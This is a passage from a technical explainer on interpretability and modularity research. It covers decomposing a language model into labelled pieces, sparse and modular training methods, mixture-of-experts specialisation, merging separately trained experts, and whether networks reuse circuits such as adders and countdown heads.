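In a third case, the effect of a query piece depends on which key pieces are present. The query piece responds strongly to verbs such as "is", "was" and "seems". When the verb follows "it" or "there", this response usually changes the output, because key pieces for those words are present for it to match. The piece responds the same way after "he" or "they", but the response usually makes no difference to the output.

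### How the model predicts "her"

Given "The princess lost", the model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her". Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of pieces that keeps this prediction likely, and traced how strongly each piece in the set affects the others.

They found two main paths. On the first, pieces in the first layer's MLP respond to "princess". Attention in the last layer carries that information to the position of "lost", where an output piece raises the probability of "her". Removing that output piece from the original model changes its top prediction to "his". On the second path, pieces in the third layer's MLP respond to the verb "lost" and raise the probability of pronouns that can follow it.

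If the search simply removes all the other pieces, it ends with six, which lie almost exactly on these two paths. These six give "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than in the full model, and also produce "her" after "The lady lost". This looks like a complete and very readable explanation.

The six pieces fail the adversarial test. When the other pieces are partly restored in the most damaging combination, the probability of "her" falls below 0.0005. When the researchers required robustness from the start, the search kept 150 pieces, and the worst combination tested during the search left the probability at 0.443. The six pieces are enough to produce the word, but many others help suppress competing predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues did not try to explain all 150. They suspect that much earlier research on circuits has the same problem, since most of it tested only one way of removing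 the rest of the network.

For the similar sentence "The prince lost his crown", the search kept 160 pieces, including 95 of the 150 in the larger set from the princess example, at the same positions. The pieces that carry "female" were missing, as they should be. The pieces in their place seem less specific to gender, which suggests that "his" is the model's default.

### Combining explanations of single inputs

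An explanation of one sentence has limited use unless it still holds when someone adds an explanation of another sentence. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that their third requirement makes this possible.

Suppose the model needs the set of pieces S₁ on one input and the set S₂ on another. If it runs on the first input with every piece in either set, it has all of S₁ plus some pieces that this input doesn't need. By the third requirement, the extra pieces make no difference, so the output is still right. The same is true of the second input. Adding more inputs in this way could produce a combined set that explains a whole kind of behaviour, such as closing brackets, and eventually the whole model.

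Without the requirement, a worthless decomposition could look perfect. Someone could invent a separate component for each training text that reproduces the model's output on that text, and mark it as unneeded for every other text. Every output would be correct with only the needed component in place, but the components would form a lookup table with no relation to how the model works, and adding two of them together would ruin both outputs.

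The argument resembles the rule that lets a type checker reason from parts to wholes, except that each step is approximate. Small errors could accumulate as the sets grow, and the 160-step search found some combinations that fail badly. The researchers say it is unclear how robust their decomposition needs to be for this purpose, or whether it is robust enough. As a practical standard, they suggest that it should withstand the removals people are likely to make when they study or edit the model.

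### Editing a piece by hand

If a piece does what its label says, changing it should have a predictable effect. Six pieces in the third layer's MLP respond to the first character of emoticons such as ":)" and ";)", but weakly or not at all to the same characters elsewhere. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced the write direction of one of these pieces with a multiple of the direction that makes the token "o" more likely. Without further training, the edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, like ":o".

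To measure the side effects, they compared the edited model's predictions with the original's on the 20 tokens either side of each emoticon and on unrelated text. They then compared the edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small low-rank change to a weight matrix. LoRA with 10 training examples had a better trade-off than the hand edit near the emoticons but a worse one in unrelated text. With 947 examples, LoRA had a better trade-off in both.

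Goodfire employs half of the researchers, and its *Paper Summary* presents the edit as a demonstration that VPD identifies "real computational machinery". The edit is good evidence that this piece reads something specific to emoticons, because otherwise the model would have started writing "o" in other places. But LoRA made a cleaner change without identifying any machinery, so a clean edit can't show that the decomposition as a whole is right. The researchers also say they chose the example because the model seemed to have a few pieces devoted to emoticons, so most behaviours may be harder to isolate.

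### Is a piece's description a type?

The description "returns (v · x) · u" is exact for a piece in any network, but it leaves out what the numbers stand for, just as "returns 1.8 times its input plus 32" leaves out that the input is in Celsius and the output in Fahrenheit.

A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote the descriptions of what the pieces are for. For each piece, it received some statistics and up to 30 examples of text in which the piece mattered, and it wrote a label of about eight words. The examples are often coherent. In another test, a language model had to pick out the passage that didn't belong with the others, and it did about as well for VPD's pieces as for ordinary transcoder features, once the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. But the labels summarise only a sample, and the researchers found some that had missed part of what a piece does. One piece on the "female"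 path also responds to scientific text.

VPD's importance values are more precise than these labels, and they can be read as a contract:

```
if    a set of pieces has importance 0 on an input
then  weakening those pieces in any way barely changes the model's predictions
```

This statement is useful, but it concerns the whole model and doesn't specify what a piece returns. A checker also couldn't test the assumption from the piece's inputs alone, because the importance network uses vectors from all 24 matrices, including later ones, and from later tokens in the text. Judging by its listed dimensions, the importance network has roughly 540 million weights, about eight times as many as the model it describes.

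The guarantee is also unproved. Unlike Marabou's complete search in the car example, VPD's search follows gradients for a limited number of steps and can miss counterexamples. It does find counterexamples when run for 160 steps.

A checker also can't yet work out what two labelled pieces do together from what each does alone. The graph for "her" estimates how strongly one piece affects another on a particular sentence, but it doesn't give the function that connects them, so nobody could compute the model's output from the graph alone. Many pieces meet at each neuron's nonlinear step, where the effect of one can depend on all the others, as the effect of removing P depended on the relu. Preliminary measurements suggest that these interactions are simpler than they could be, but a checker can't account for them until researchers can describe them.

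The pieces also vary between runs. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the same model several times from different random starts and matched each piece with its closest counterpart in another run. The average similarity was 0.28, where 1 is a perfect match and untrained pieces score 0.01. They are unsure how much this matters, because a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. But it means that a label made for one decomposition may not fit any piece in another decomposition of the same model.

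All this evidence comes from a few behaviours of a model that the researchers call small. They expect larger models to need a larger importance network and possibly more steps of adversarial search. They also lack a general measure of how simple a piece is. Their method groups only pieces that matter at the same token, so it can miss a mechanism whose query and key pieces act at different tokens.

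## Training networks so that their parts stay separate

A method like VPD can find only the separation that training has left in the weights. Ordinary training reduces the error, but the separate and entangled networks for p and q have the same error, so reducing it does not favor the separate one. Chindemi and Grewe conclude that designers should build the separation into training.

Researchers have tried to keep a network's parts separate by penalizing connections, controlling which units each class activates, selecting weights separately for each input, and training different parts on different data. Several of these methods produce parts that an engineer can switch off with little damage to the rest of the network. It is much harder to produce parts with reliable labels for what they accept and return.

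### Charging for connections

In brain-inspired modular training, which Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) introduced in *Seeing is Believing*, each neuron has a position in space and long connections cost more than short ones:

```
loss = prediction error + λ · sum of (length × |weight|)
```

The number λ sets how heavily training penalises connections relative to errors. Suppose the p and q networks lie on a grid where a straight connection has length 1 and a diagonal one has length 2. The separate network has four straight connections of weight 1, so its penalty is 4. Reversing the order of its hidden units makes every connection diagonal and raises the penalty to 8. The entangled network has a penalty of 9, and rescaling its units can't reduce it below about 8.5. The penalty therefore favours separate parts, and it also determines the order and scale of the units, which ordinary training leaves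 to chance. Small weight changes can't easily move a neuron to a better position, so the program also swaps neurons whenever a swap reduces the penalty.

Liu and colleagues trained a small network to compute two unrelated formulas, and it split visibly into two halves. This raised its error by 28%. The error rose elevenfold on a different formula, but accuracy on handwritten digits fell only from 98.5% to 98%.

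Separate wiring doesn't guarantee separate functions, however. A network that learned to add numbers modulo 59 (keeping only the remainder after division by 59) developed three parallel branches. Removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Each branch must therefore do only part of the computation, even though Liu and colleagues compare the branches to voters. If each voter were right alone, the remaining two would still get the answer. Labelling any single branch "adds modulo 59" would therefore be wrong.

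### Transformers with very few weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) applied a stricter rule to language models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After each training step, they keep the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The number they keep shrinks during training until, in the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remains. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes it hard to spread one concept over many neurons.

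The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks in Python code, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when they froze the rest of the model at its average values. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models with the same loss on general code.

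The circuit that closes strings has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second forward to determine the closing mark. These descriptions are close to type labels. But the two neurons and two attention channels involved have 41 connections to the rest of the model, so a label based on this task leaves out 32 of them. When Gao and colleagues checked the circuit's units on general code, only some had a single meaning.

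A second circuit shows that a fuller label would need to include assumptions about the input. The circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average, and the model did choose the wrong closing bracket when given one. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. In contract terms, the guarantee "detects nested lists" depends on an assumption about length, which the researchers found by understanding the circuit.

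Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Making a model wider without adding nonzero weights made it more capable and its circuits easier to interpret, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect the method to produce frontier models. As an alternative, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps between their internal vectors. When they changed the sparse model's "quote type" signal and mapped the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other type of quotation mark.

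In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked how many single weights can be labeled. They removed one weight at a time and had a language model write a short Python function describing where in the text the network's predictions changed. They then tested the description by restoring the weight only where the description applied. If removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010 and this partial restoration reduces the increase to 0.001, the description accounts for 90% of the effect. A description passed if it accounted for at least 75% of the effect, restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%, and the result held on new text.

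In the sparse model from Gao and colleagues, 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled passed. In another pair of models with the same architecture, 9.6% passed in the sparse version and 1.5% in the dense one. Sparsity helps a great deal, but most of the nonzero weights still lack a short label. The labels also describe only when a weight matters, such as near words like "shouted". A type would also have to specify which predictions the weight strengthens.

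### One module for each class

*DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training*, by Ngo, Hassan and colleagues (2024), describes a method called MODA that puts the pressure on activations (the units' outputs) instead of connections. It trains an image classifier with three extra penalties:

```
loss = classification error + affinity + dispersion + 0.3 · compactness
```

The affinity penalty is high when two images of the same class activate different units. The dispersion penalty is high when images of different classes activate the same units. Both compare the direction of the activation vectors and ignore their length, so (4, 2, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 0, 0) count as identical, while (4, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 3, 1) have zero similarity. The compactness penalty pushes activations towards zero, so that each class uses few units.

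After training, the module for a class consists of the units that are active on at least 90% of that class's training images, and their weights. On a set of photographs with ten classes, the average module contained 2.7% of the network's weights. Ngo and colleagues joined modules into classifiers for every possible selection of classes. Without retraining, these classifiers averaged 94.5% accuracy, compared with 95.2% for a normally trained network. With 100 classes, both scored 78.2%.

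On average, two modules in the ten-class network share 1.4% of its weights, which is about half of a module. Nearly all the sharing is in the early layers. Two modules have more than 99% of the weights in common in the first three convolutional layers (which detect local patterns such as edges) and less than 0.15% in the last three. An engineer can therefore remove the cat module without affecting how the network recognizes trucks, but changing the early weights to improve recognition of cats could affect every class.

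Each module takes a photograph and returns a score for one class. The photograph's format has a meaning outside the network, so the input half of the label is sound. The score has no fixed unit, and a 7 from one network might mean no more than a 3 from another. When Ngo and colleagues replaced a weak network's module with one from a stronger network, they ran the two side by side and trained a small extra layer to make the scores comparable. Accuracy on the replaced class rose by 12 points on average. MODA yields parts with usable labels at the network's inputs and outputs, but its internal layers still depend on shared, unlabelled features.

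### Selecting the weights for each input

Chindemi and Grewe propose building networks from weight operators, which are groups of weights that each perform one transformation. The network selects an operator when an input requires its transformation, and learning changes only the selected operators.

Pokel and Grewe (2026) built a version of this idea in *Learning Compositional Latent Structure with Vector Networks*. Each layer has a library of rank-one matrices called atoms, similar to the pieces that VPD extracts from a finished model. An atom has an input direction s and an output direction u. For each input x, the layer searches for a list of coefficients g, one for each atom, that minimises:

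```
½·|x − Sg|²  +  λ · (sum of |g|)  +  ½·|t − Ug|²
```

S contains all the input directions, U contains all the output directions, and t is a target from the layer above. The first term makes the selected atoms reconstruct the input, the second keeps their number small, and the third makes their combined output match the target. The layer sends Ug upwards, sometimes through a relu, and the network repeats upward and downward passes until the coefficients settle.

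Learning takes place only after the coefficients have settled. Each atom's input direction changes in proportion to its coefficient times the remaining error, x − Sg, and its output direction changes in proportion to its coefficient times t − Ug. For example, suppose a top layer, which has no target, has two atoms with input directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). If λ is 0.2 and the input is (3, 0.1), the coefficients settle at 2.8 and 0. The remaining error is (0.2, 0.1), which changes only the first atom because the second atom's coefficient is 0.

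Pokel and Grewe tested whether these networks could handle new combinations of familiar things. In one test, networks learned to predict the acceleration of five bodies under a single force: gravity, drag, a spring or the Lorentz force on moving charges. The test then combined several forces, sometimes with fewer bodies. The Vector Network had a lower error than every alternative, including a transformer and a system with a separate hand-designed subnetwork for each force. In some tests on images of digits, its error was about a tenth that of comparable networks.

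Many of these tests suit the Vector Network's design. The network reconstructs its input as a sum of atoms, so adding two sets of coefficients adds their reconstructions exactly, and forces and some of the image combinations also add. On one-dimensional signals, a transformer was better than the Vector Network at reconstructing unseen combinations, both simple sums and nested functions, but the Vector Network did better when the researchers hid part of the signal so that copying the input no longer helped.

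Finding the right atoms also becomes harder as they overlap more. Let μ be the largest overlap between the effects of any two atoms, from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). Pokel and Grewe show that an idealised version of the search always finds the right combination of k atoms if k is less than ½·(1 + 1/μ). This guarantee covers combinations of up to ten atoms when μ is 0.05, but only up to two when μ is 0.2.

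The repeated passes make a Vector Network much slower than an ordinary one. More importantly for labels, the results don't show what any single atom does. Chindemi and Grewe concede that no one has yet shown that individual operators correspond to the forces or other components in the tests, or that they keep the same role in different contexts. The network can switch atoms on and off for each input, but for now a label such as "gravity" would be a guess.

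### Why a router doesn't give each expert one job

Many large language models already switch parts on and off. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each MLP block with several smaller blocks called experts. A router scores the experts for every token and runs only the top few. This resembles a program that calls a different function for each kind of input.

But training rewards the router for accurate predictions and for spreading tokens evenly over the experts, and neither goal requires an expert to do one recognisable job. According to *RouterInterp* (2026), each expert typically handles a scattered set of very narrow topics instead of one coherent subject. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) concludes that there is no reason to expect routing to follow human categories without an explicit training objective.

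Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) measured the consequences in *EMO*. They grouped tokens by the experts that processed them. In a standard model, the groups had descriptions such as "prepositions" and "definite articles", so a single document on medicine used experts from across the model. When they kept only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a subject, scores fell by about 10 points. Scores still fell sharply when they chose the experts in a more elaborate way.

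Their remedy is to restrict which experts each document can use during training. For each document, the router uses its average scores over all the tokens to pick a pool of experts, and every token must use experts from that pool. The size of the pool varies at random so that the model doesn't depend on one size. They also balance the experts' workload over many documents at once, since balancing it within a few documents would conflict with restricting each document to its pool.

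With this training, keeping only a quarter of the experts lowered scores by about 1 point, and keeping an eighth lowered them by about 3. The groups now had descriptions such as "health, medical & wellness". The full model scored 0.8 to 1.9 points lower than the standard one on four sets of benchmarks and 0.4 higher on a fifth. This is good evidence that training can create separable parts that selecting experts from a standard model can't recover. The groups can be kept or removed by topic, but a label such as "health" describes the documents that use a group, not the vectors that the group accepts and returns.

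### Experts trained apart and joined later

Another approach trains each expert on its own data, possibly in a different organisation. *FlexOlmo*, by Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), starts from one public language model. Each data owner copies the model's MLP blocks and adds the copy as a second expert beside the original. The owner then trains only the copy and its row of the router, keeping the attention layers and the original expert frozen. Shi and colleagues join the experts by putting them side by side and stacking their router rows.

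The frozen layers are what lets the experts fit together. Every expert learns to use the same residual stream, in the same coordinates, next to the same partner. Without this coordinated training, most of the benefit disappears:

| Model | Average score | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 | 8.1 |
| Joined experts, without coordinated training | 38.8 | 19.3 |
| Joined experts, with coordinated training | 46.7 | 51.5 |
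| One mixture-of-experts trained on all the data, same computation | 46.3 | 49.4 |
| The same, with twice the computation | 51.5 | 53.4 |

Removing an expert also removes every weight trained on its owner's data. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert from a larger version of the model, it got worse at writing news, but its performance on unrelated tasks barely changed. The label "contains no weights trained on this dataset" is therefore exactly true, though it describes where the weights came from rather than what they do.

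*Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to later stages of training, where freezing the shared layers stopped working. An expert for using software tools has to learn new special tokens, and with frozen layers it scored 20.3 on tool use, hardly better than an untrained model. Unfreezing the layers that handle tokens raised the score to 46.4. The researchers therefore let the shared layers change in the later stages, average the copies and train a new router on a small sample of data.

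The joined model scored 49.1 overall, compared with 50.5 for retraining on everything together. Its parts are replaceable. Swapping in a better programming expert raised the programming score from 33.4 to 49.9, and no other category moved by more than 2 points. Averaging whole models after long separate training gave a score of 6.5, below the 31.3 of the model they started from.

The experts are less self-contained than their names suggest. The model scored 56.2 in mathematics when all five experts ran on every token, but only 23.4 when two did. Before the merger, the mathematics expert and the original model had scored 55.8 as a pair, so the router probably often fails to choose the expert that a token needs.

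Strict specialisation can also make parts harder to combine. Morrison and colleagues found that a mathematics expert whose instruction training used only mathematics scored 25.8 overall, compared with 36.8 when they mixed in general data. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models joined by averaging their weights. Models trained on a mixture of goals combined well over a wide range of proportions, while narrow specialists lost one skill as they gained another.

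All these experts depend on the model they started from, and Morrison and colleagues would have to retrain every expert to upgrade that model. In *FlexMoRE* (2026), a variant of FlexOlmo with smaller experts, each small expert needs a record of which full-size expert it builds on. Software could check this record before joining the parts, much as Vehicle compares hashes. A label that names a shared ancestor can cover many separately trained parts, unlike NeMo's labels, which each cover one training run. Such a label shows that the parts started with the same conventions, which is less than a full type would show and doesn't guarantee that the combination will work well.

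## Whether ordinary training produces reusable parts

Sparse training, coordinated experts and Vector Networks all require extra computation or restrict how a model can learn. These methods would be unnecessary if ordinary training already produced reusable parts. Whether it does is the first point of disagreement between the main views, and Chindemi and Grewe doubt that ordinary training produces such parts.

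A programmer who needs addition in two places writes one function and calls it twice. Researchers can test whether a network does something similar by finding the weights it uses for each addition and comparing them.

### Finding a part with a mask

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) froze the weights of networks that had already learned a whole task. They gave each weight a switch that either kept it or set it to zero, and trained the switches on one part of the task, such as addition. Each switch began with a 90% chance of keeping its weight. A penalty pushed this chance down, so it stayed high only if the subtask needed the weight. After training, they fixed each switch to "keep" if its chance was above 50% and to "remove" otherwise. The list of settings is a binary mask, and the weights it keeps form a subnetwork for addition. The switches couldn't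 otherwise change the weights, because training adjustable weights might have built a new function instead of revealing an existing one.

The researchers looked for two properties:

- Specialisation: different functions use different weights.
- Reuse: the same function uses the same weights wherever the network needs it.

One experiment tested specialisation in networks trained to either add or multiply two numbers modulo 100, with an extra input to select the operation. The subnetworks for the two operations shared many weights in the input and output layers but fewer in the layers between. With only the weights for addition, a feedforward network added the numbers even when the extra input selected multiplication. But the separation was far from complete, since removing the weights for multiplication also cut accuracy on addition to 20%.

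### Addition learned twice

The reuse task was to take four numbers, a, b, c and d, and return a + b and c + d, again modulo 100. Each sum had its own input and output units, but both followed the same rule and used the same range of numbers, so one adder could have served for both. A feedforward network can't put two pairs of numbers through the same hidden units at once, so the researchers gave it one pair at a time and set the other pair to zero. They also tested an LSTM, a recurrent network that could compute the sums one after the other.

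| Weights kept | Network | First sum | Second sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those for the first sum | Feedforward | 100% | 1% |
| Only those for the first sum | LSTM | 100% | 1% |
| All except those for the first sum | Feedforward | 20% | 94% |
| All except those for the first sum | LSTM | 2% | 100% |

Random guessing would give 1% accuracy. The weights used for the first sum were useless for computing the second, which barely depended on them, so the networks had learned addition separately for each sum.

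The method can detect reuse when it exists. Csordás and colleagues edited a feedforward network by hand so that both pairs reached the hidden layers in exactly the same form. The masks for the two sums then shared nearly all their weights in those layers.

Some of the separation in the table was unavoidable, because the two sums have different input and output units. When the researchers removed the first sum's weights only from the hidden layers, accuracy on the second sum was still 97% in the LSTM but only 62% in the feedforward network. When they also kept every weight in the input and output layers, including those that neither sum needed, accuracy was about 90% on both sums, even the one whose hidden weights they had removed. They suggest that the network contains several subnetworks that can each add fairly well, though they could not fully explain the result. If so, the networks learned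 addition more than twice, and a mask finds only one of the subnetworks that can add.

A test on language gave a similar result. Networks learned to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of moves. The researchers then trained a mask on examples in which "jump" appeared only by itself, while other verbs appeared with words like "twice". With the mask applied, accuracy on combinations such as "jump twice" fell sharply. If the network had one rule for "twice", the mask would have kept it and these combinations would still have worked. In the LSTM, the mask had removed almost half of the output weights for the jump move.

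### Why the networks didn't reuse their adder

Csordás and colleagues think the main obstacle is routing, or getting data to the right part and back. When a program calls a function, the call delivers the arguments unchanged. A standard network can move data only through its weights, which usually also change how the data is represented. So c and d may reach the adder in a different representation from a and b, which would break Olah's condition for joining layers. In the hand-edited network, the researchers had imposed a common representation. Training didn't have to produce one, because two separate adders also gave the right answers.

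In these experiments, how many weights two operations shared depended more on whether they had the same inputs and outputs than on whether they were the same operation, so addition and multiplication shared more weights than two additions did.

The researchers doubted that attention would solve the problem. A transformer applies the same weights at every token, so it could in principle use one multiplier for both products in a·b + c·d. But in a·b·c, the second multiplication depends on the result of the first, so it has to take place in a later layer, which has its own weights.

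### Operations that language models reuse

In a language model, words and numbers all enter through the same table of token vectors and pass through the same residual stream. If common inputs and outputs encourage sharing, language models should reuse parts more than the small networks of 2020 did, and several studies from 2026 suggest that they do.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14 using a general base-10 adder, and converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months in a circle and could count around that circle in steps of a twelfth. The features it uses for the sum repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, not every 12. So the model has learned to convert different inputs to a form that one adder accepts,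 which the double-addition networks did not learn to do.

A second example comes from *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026). The researchers gave the larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct prompts such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'". Three attention heads in one layer compare the current position with the target length, and their combined output grows as the end approaches. The model also uses these heads when the prompt never states a length. After two random strings of equal length, for example, it predicts that a third will end at the same point. When the researchers replaced the vectors at the ends of the first two strings with vectors from shorter strings, the model predicted an earlier end for the third.

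The model also stores different kinds of length in a similar way. The vector for a sentence length in words most closely matches the vector for a string length that is a fixed multiple of it. If the multiple were three, a 10-word sentence would match a 30-character string. Dunefsky and colleagues searched ordinary text for places where the heads were active and found further uses, such as formatting tables and predicting where a quoted tweet ends.

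Reuse can also be partial. de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, gave 13 language models the same sums in digits and in words. For each format, they took the 1% of MLP neurons that mattered most as the circuit. They measured overlap as the number of neurons in both circuits divided by the number in either:

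| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with the circuit for digits |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

An overlap of 0.145 means that the two circuits share about a quarter of their neurons, compared with 1% for random selections of the same size. Models with more overlap were also better at sums in English words. When a model hardly used its digit circuit on a sum in words, its answer was almost always wrong, but using the circuit didn't guarantee a right answer. De Varda and colleagues point out that they identified which neurons the formats share, but not what those neurons compute.

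*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) similarly reports that the neurons that matter most for arithmetic are largely the same across symbols, computer code and word problems, while less important ones are increasingly specific to one format.

### Joining circuits

If circuits are reusable parts, researchers should be able to combine them to do new things. Mondorf, Wold and Plank tested this in *Circuit Compositions* (2024) on a small transformer that had learned ten string-editing operations. They found a circuit for each operation by masking neurons, much as Csordás and colleagues had masked weights, and replaced the output of each removed neuron with its average value. They joined two circuits by keeping every neuron that belonged to either.

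For the string ABCD, "repeat" gives ABCDABCD, "reverse" gives DCBA and "echo" gives ABCDD. Neither the repeat circuit nor the reverse circuit can perform echo alone, but the two combined did so with 78% accuracy. Combining the circuits for "swap" (DBCA) and "reverse" gave 33% accuracy on "shift" (BCDA), which was also better than either circuit alone.

These results are weaker evidence for modules than they appear. The full model had already learned to echo and shift, so the joined circuits recovered existing abilities. No one could have predicted the results from the circuits' labels either, since repeating ABCD and then reversing it gives DCBADCBA, which is not an echo. Joining circuits also impaired their original abilities. The reverse circuit reversed strings with 96% accuracy alone, but only 45% when joined to the swap circuit. The order of joining also matters, because the average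 values used for the removed neurons come from the first circuit's task.

In *CircuitTree*, Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) joined many more circuits. They began with 39 from the speech model HuBERT. Each detects one English vowel or consonant in a recorded syllable. Simply combining the masks worked badly. Some circuits keep 2–3% of the weights and others 15–20%, so the larger ones dominated. A weight that one circuit needs can also interfere with another.

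The method rescales the circuits to compensate for differences in size, then combines their masks one matrix at a time. After each matrix, it tests every detector involved and undoes the change if any detector's score falls by more than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. A separate circuit determines whether the vowel or the consonant comes first, and a fixed template puts the two answers in that order.

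Together, the merged detectors transcribe syllables, which no single detector could do, with 64.8% accuracy. At least some of the detectors share a mask in 99.5% of the matrices, and all of them do in 30.3%. But the detectors scored 66.0% in the same arrangement before merging, so the new ability comes from the arrangement, not the shared weights. The arrangement still reuses the detectors usefully, because people defined what a detector's answer means. To do the merging inside the network, however, Wei and colleagues had to run the model on data after each proposed change.

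### Reuse, or units that are too coarse

Two circuits may overlap because the tasks use the same general operation, or because the shared unit is large enough to contain a different operation for each task. In the entangled network for p and q, for instance, the circuits for the two outputs share both hidden units, although splitting the weights into P and Q largely separates the two circuits.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured how much the choice of unit matters. They studied six tasks, from addition to school science questions, in five language models. First they built circuits from whole attention heads and MLP blocks, and then from individual MLP neurons:

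| Measurement | Heads and blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency: how much of one example's circuit consists of units that at least half of the task's examples use (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Specificity: how much more accuracy a task loses without its own circuit than without another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits of heads and blocks are stable but give little information about a particular task, while circuits of neurons are specific to a task but vary greatly from one example to the next. In one model, replacing neurons with features from a sparse autoencoder improved consistency only slightly.

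In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks share 17 components: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attend to whichever words matter for the task. Li and Subramani suggest that the blocks may do general work that every task needs, such as storing knowledge, but they accept that different features may instead share a block. Each block in this model has 8,192 neurons, so one block could hold many different features.

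Comparing neurons instead of whole blocks gives a partial test. If two tasks used the same operation inside a block, their circuits should also share neurons. Li and Subramani found almost no such overlap, except between two sets of questions from the same science exam. This supports the view that blocks are too coarse a unit, at least for unrelated tasks. But even two examples of one task share few neurons, so the test could miss an operation that uses different neurons each time.

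The search method also affects which parts are found. When Li and Subramani used two methods to find the heads and blocks for the same task, the resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.23. With one of those methods, the circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

Zheng and Shi (2026) make a stronger case for general parts in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*. A language model is more likely to complete "The capital of China is" with "Tokyo" if the prompt first says "The capital of Japan is Tokyo." Earlier researchers concluded that the heads behind this kind of copying mostly differ between relations. Zheng and Shi searched Llama-3.1-8B for the 80 heads whose removal best reduces the copying, once for each of 19 relations and once for a mixture of all 19.

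Of the 80 heads from the mixed search, 75 also appeared in at least one of the 19 separate searches, but about 63 would have appeared if each separate search had picked 80 of the model's 1,024 heads at random. The overlap with individual searches is stronger evidence, since a single relation's set shared about 33 heads with the mixed set, compared with 6 expected by chance. Heads that the separate searches rarely found had almost no effect on copying. Removing the mixed set did less damage to ordinary answers than removing the heads for one relation, as one would expect if the mixed set isolates a general copying mechanism.

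The shared heads are not necessary, however. Zheng and Shi also searched for heads within families of related relations. Removing the heads they found more than reversed the distracting sentence's effect, with an average score of 1.31, where 1 is full recovery. When they excluded every head in the mixed set and removed the family's next-best heads instead, the score was still 0.96.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example of such redundancy. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", GPT-2 should answer "Mary". Chen and colleagues found one circuit for this task, then searched for another while penalizing the use of connections from the first. Both circuits scored 100%, although they shared only 4.1% of their combined connections. So a small overlap doesn't prove that two circuits do different jobs. The same caution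 applies to *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026), which reports largely separate circuits for language and arithmetic in five models, using one search method.

A circuit that reproduces a model's behaviour may also contain more than one mechanism. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed sums with questions about which object is in which box, and searched for a single circuit. The circuit scored 0.92 on the sums and 0.70 on the boxes, where 1 matches the full model, but most of its connections belonged to only one of the two circuits they had found for the tasks separately. A single task can also involve more than one mechanism. They compared 136 pairs of task variants, such as questions about the first object in a list and questions about the eighth, and each variant's circuit worked on the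 other in only 43 pairs.

Overlap is therefore poor evidence for or against reuse unless researchers also know what the overlapping part does. The adder and the countdown heads are the most convincing cases of reuse because researchers traced the operation each performs and found it in several tasks. They also come closest to having a type. The countdown heads take a target length and a current position and return how near the end is. But their label would have to specify how the model represents both quantities, including the conversion from words to characters. So far, researchers have described that representation only by measuring the model's internal vectors.

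## What happens when parts are moved between networks

The adder and the countdown heads serve several tasks, but always inside the network that learned them, where the surrounding layers supply vectors in the form they need. Experiments that move parts into other networks differ mainly in how much the two networks share. They range from recombining pieces of a single classifier to copying a circuit into a network of random weights.

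### One module for each class

Pan and Rajan (2020), in *On Decomposing a Deep Neural Network into Modules*, tried to split trained classifiers as a programmer might split a large program. Their networks sorted small images of digits, letters, Japanese characters or clothes into ten classes, and each class got its own module. To make the module for the digit 0, they took three steps:

1. They ran 1,000 training images of zeros through the network and removed the connections of units that relu switched off.
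2. They put some connections back, using images of other digits. Without this step, the module called every image a zero.
3. They merged the other nine outputs into a single "not 0" output by averaging their weights.

All ten modules run on each image, and the most confident "yes" determines its class. Across 16 networks, classifying images this way lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.01 percentage points. But in the nine networks that lost no accuracy, each module kept about two-thirds of the connections, so the ten modules together had more than six times as many connections as the original network.

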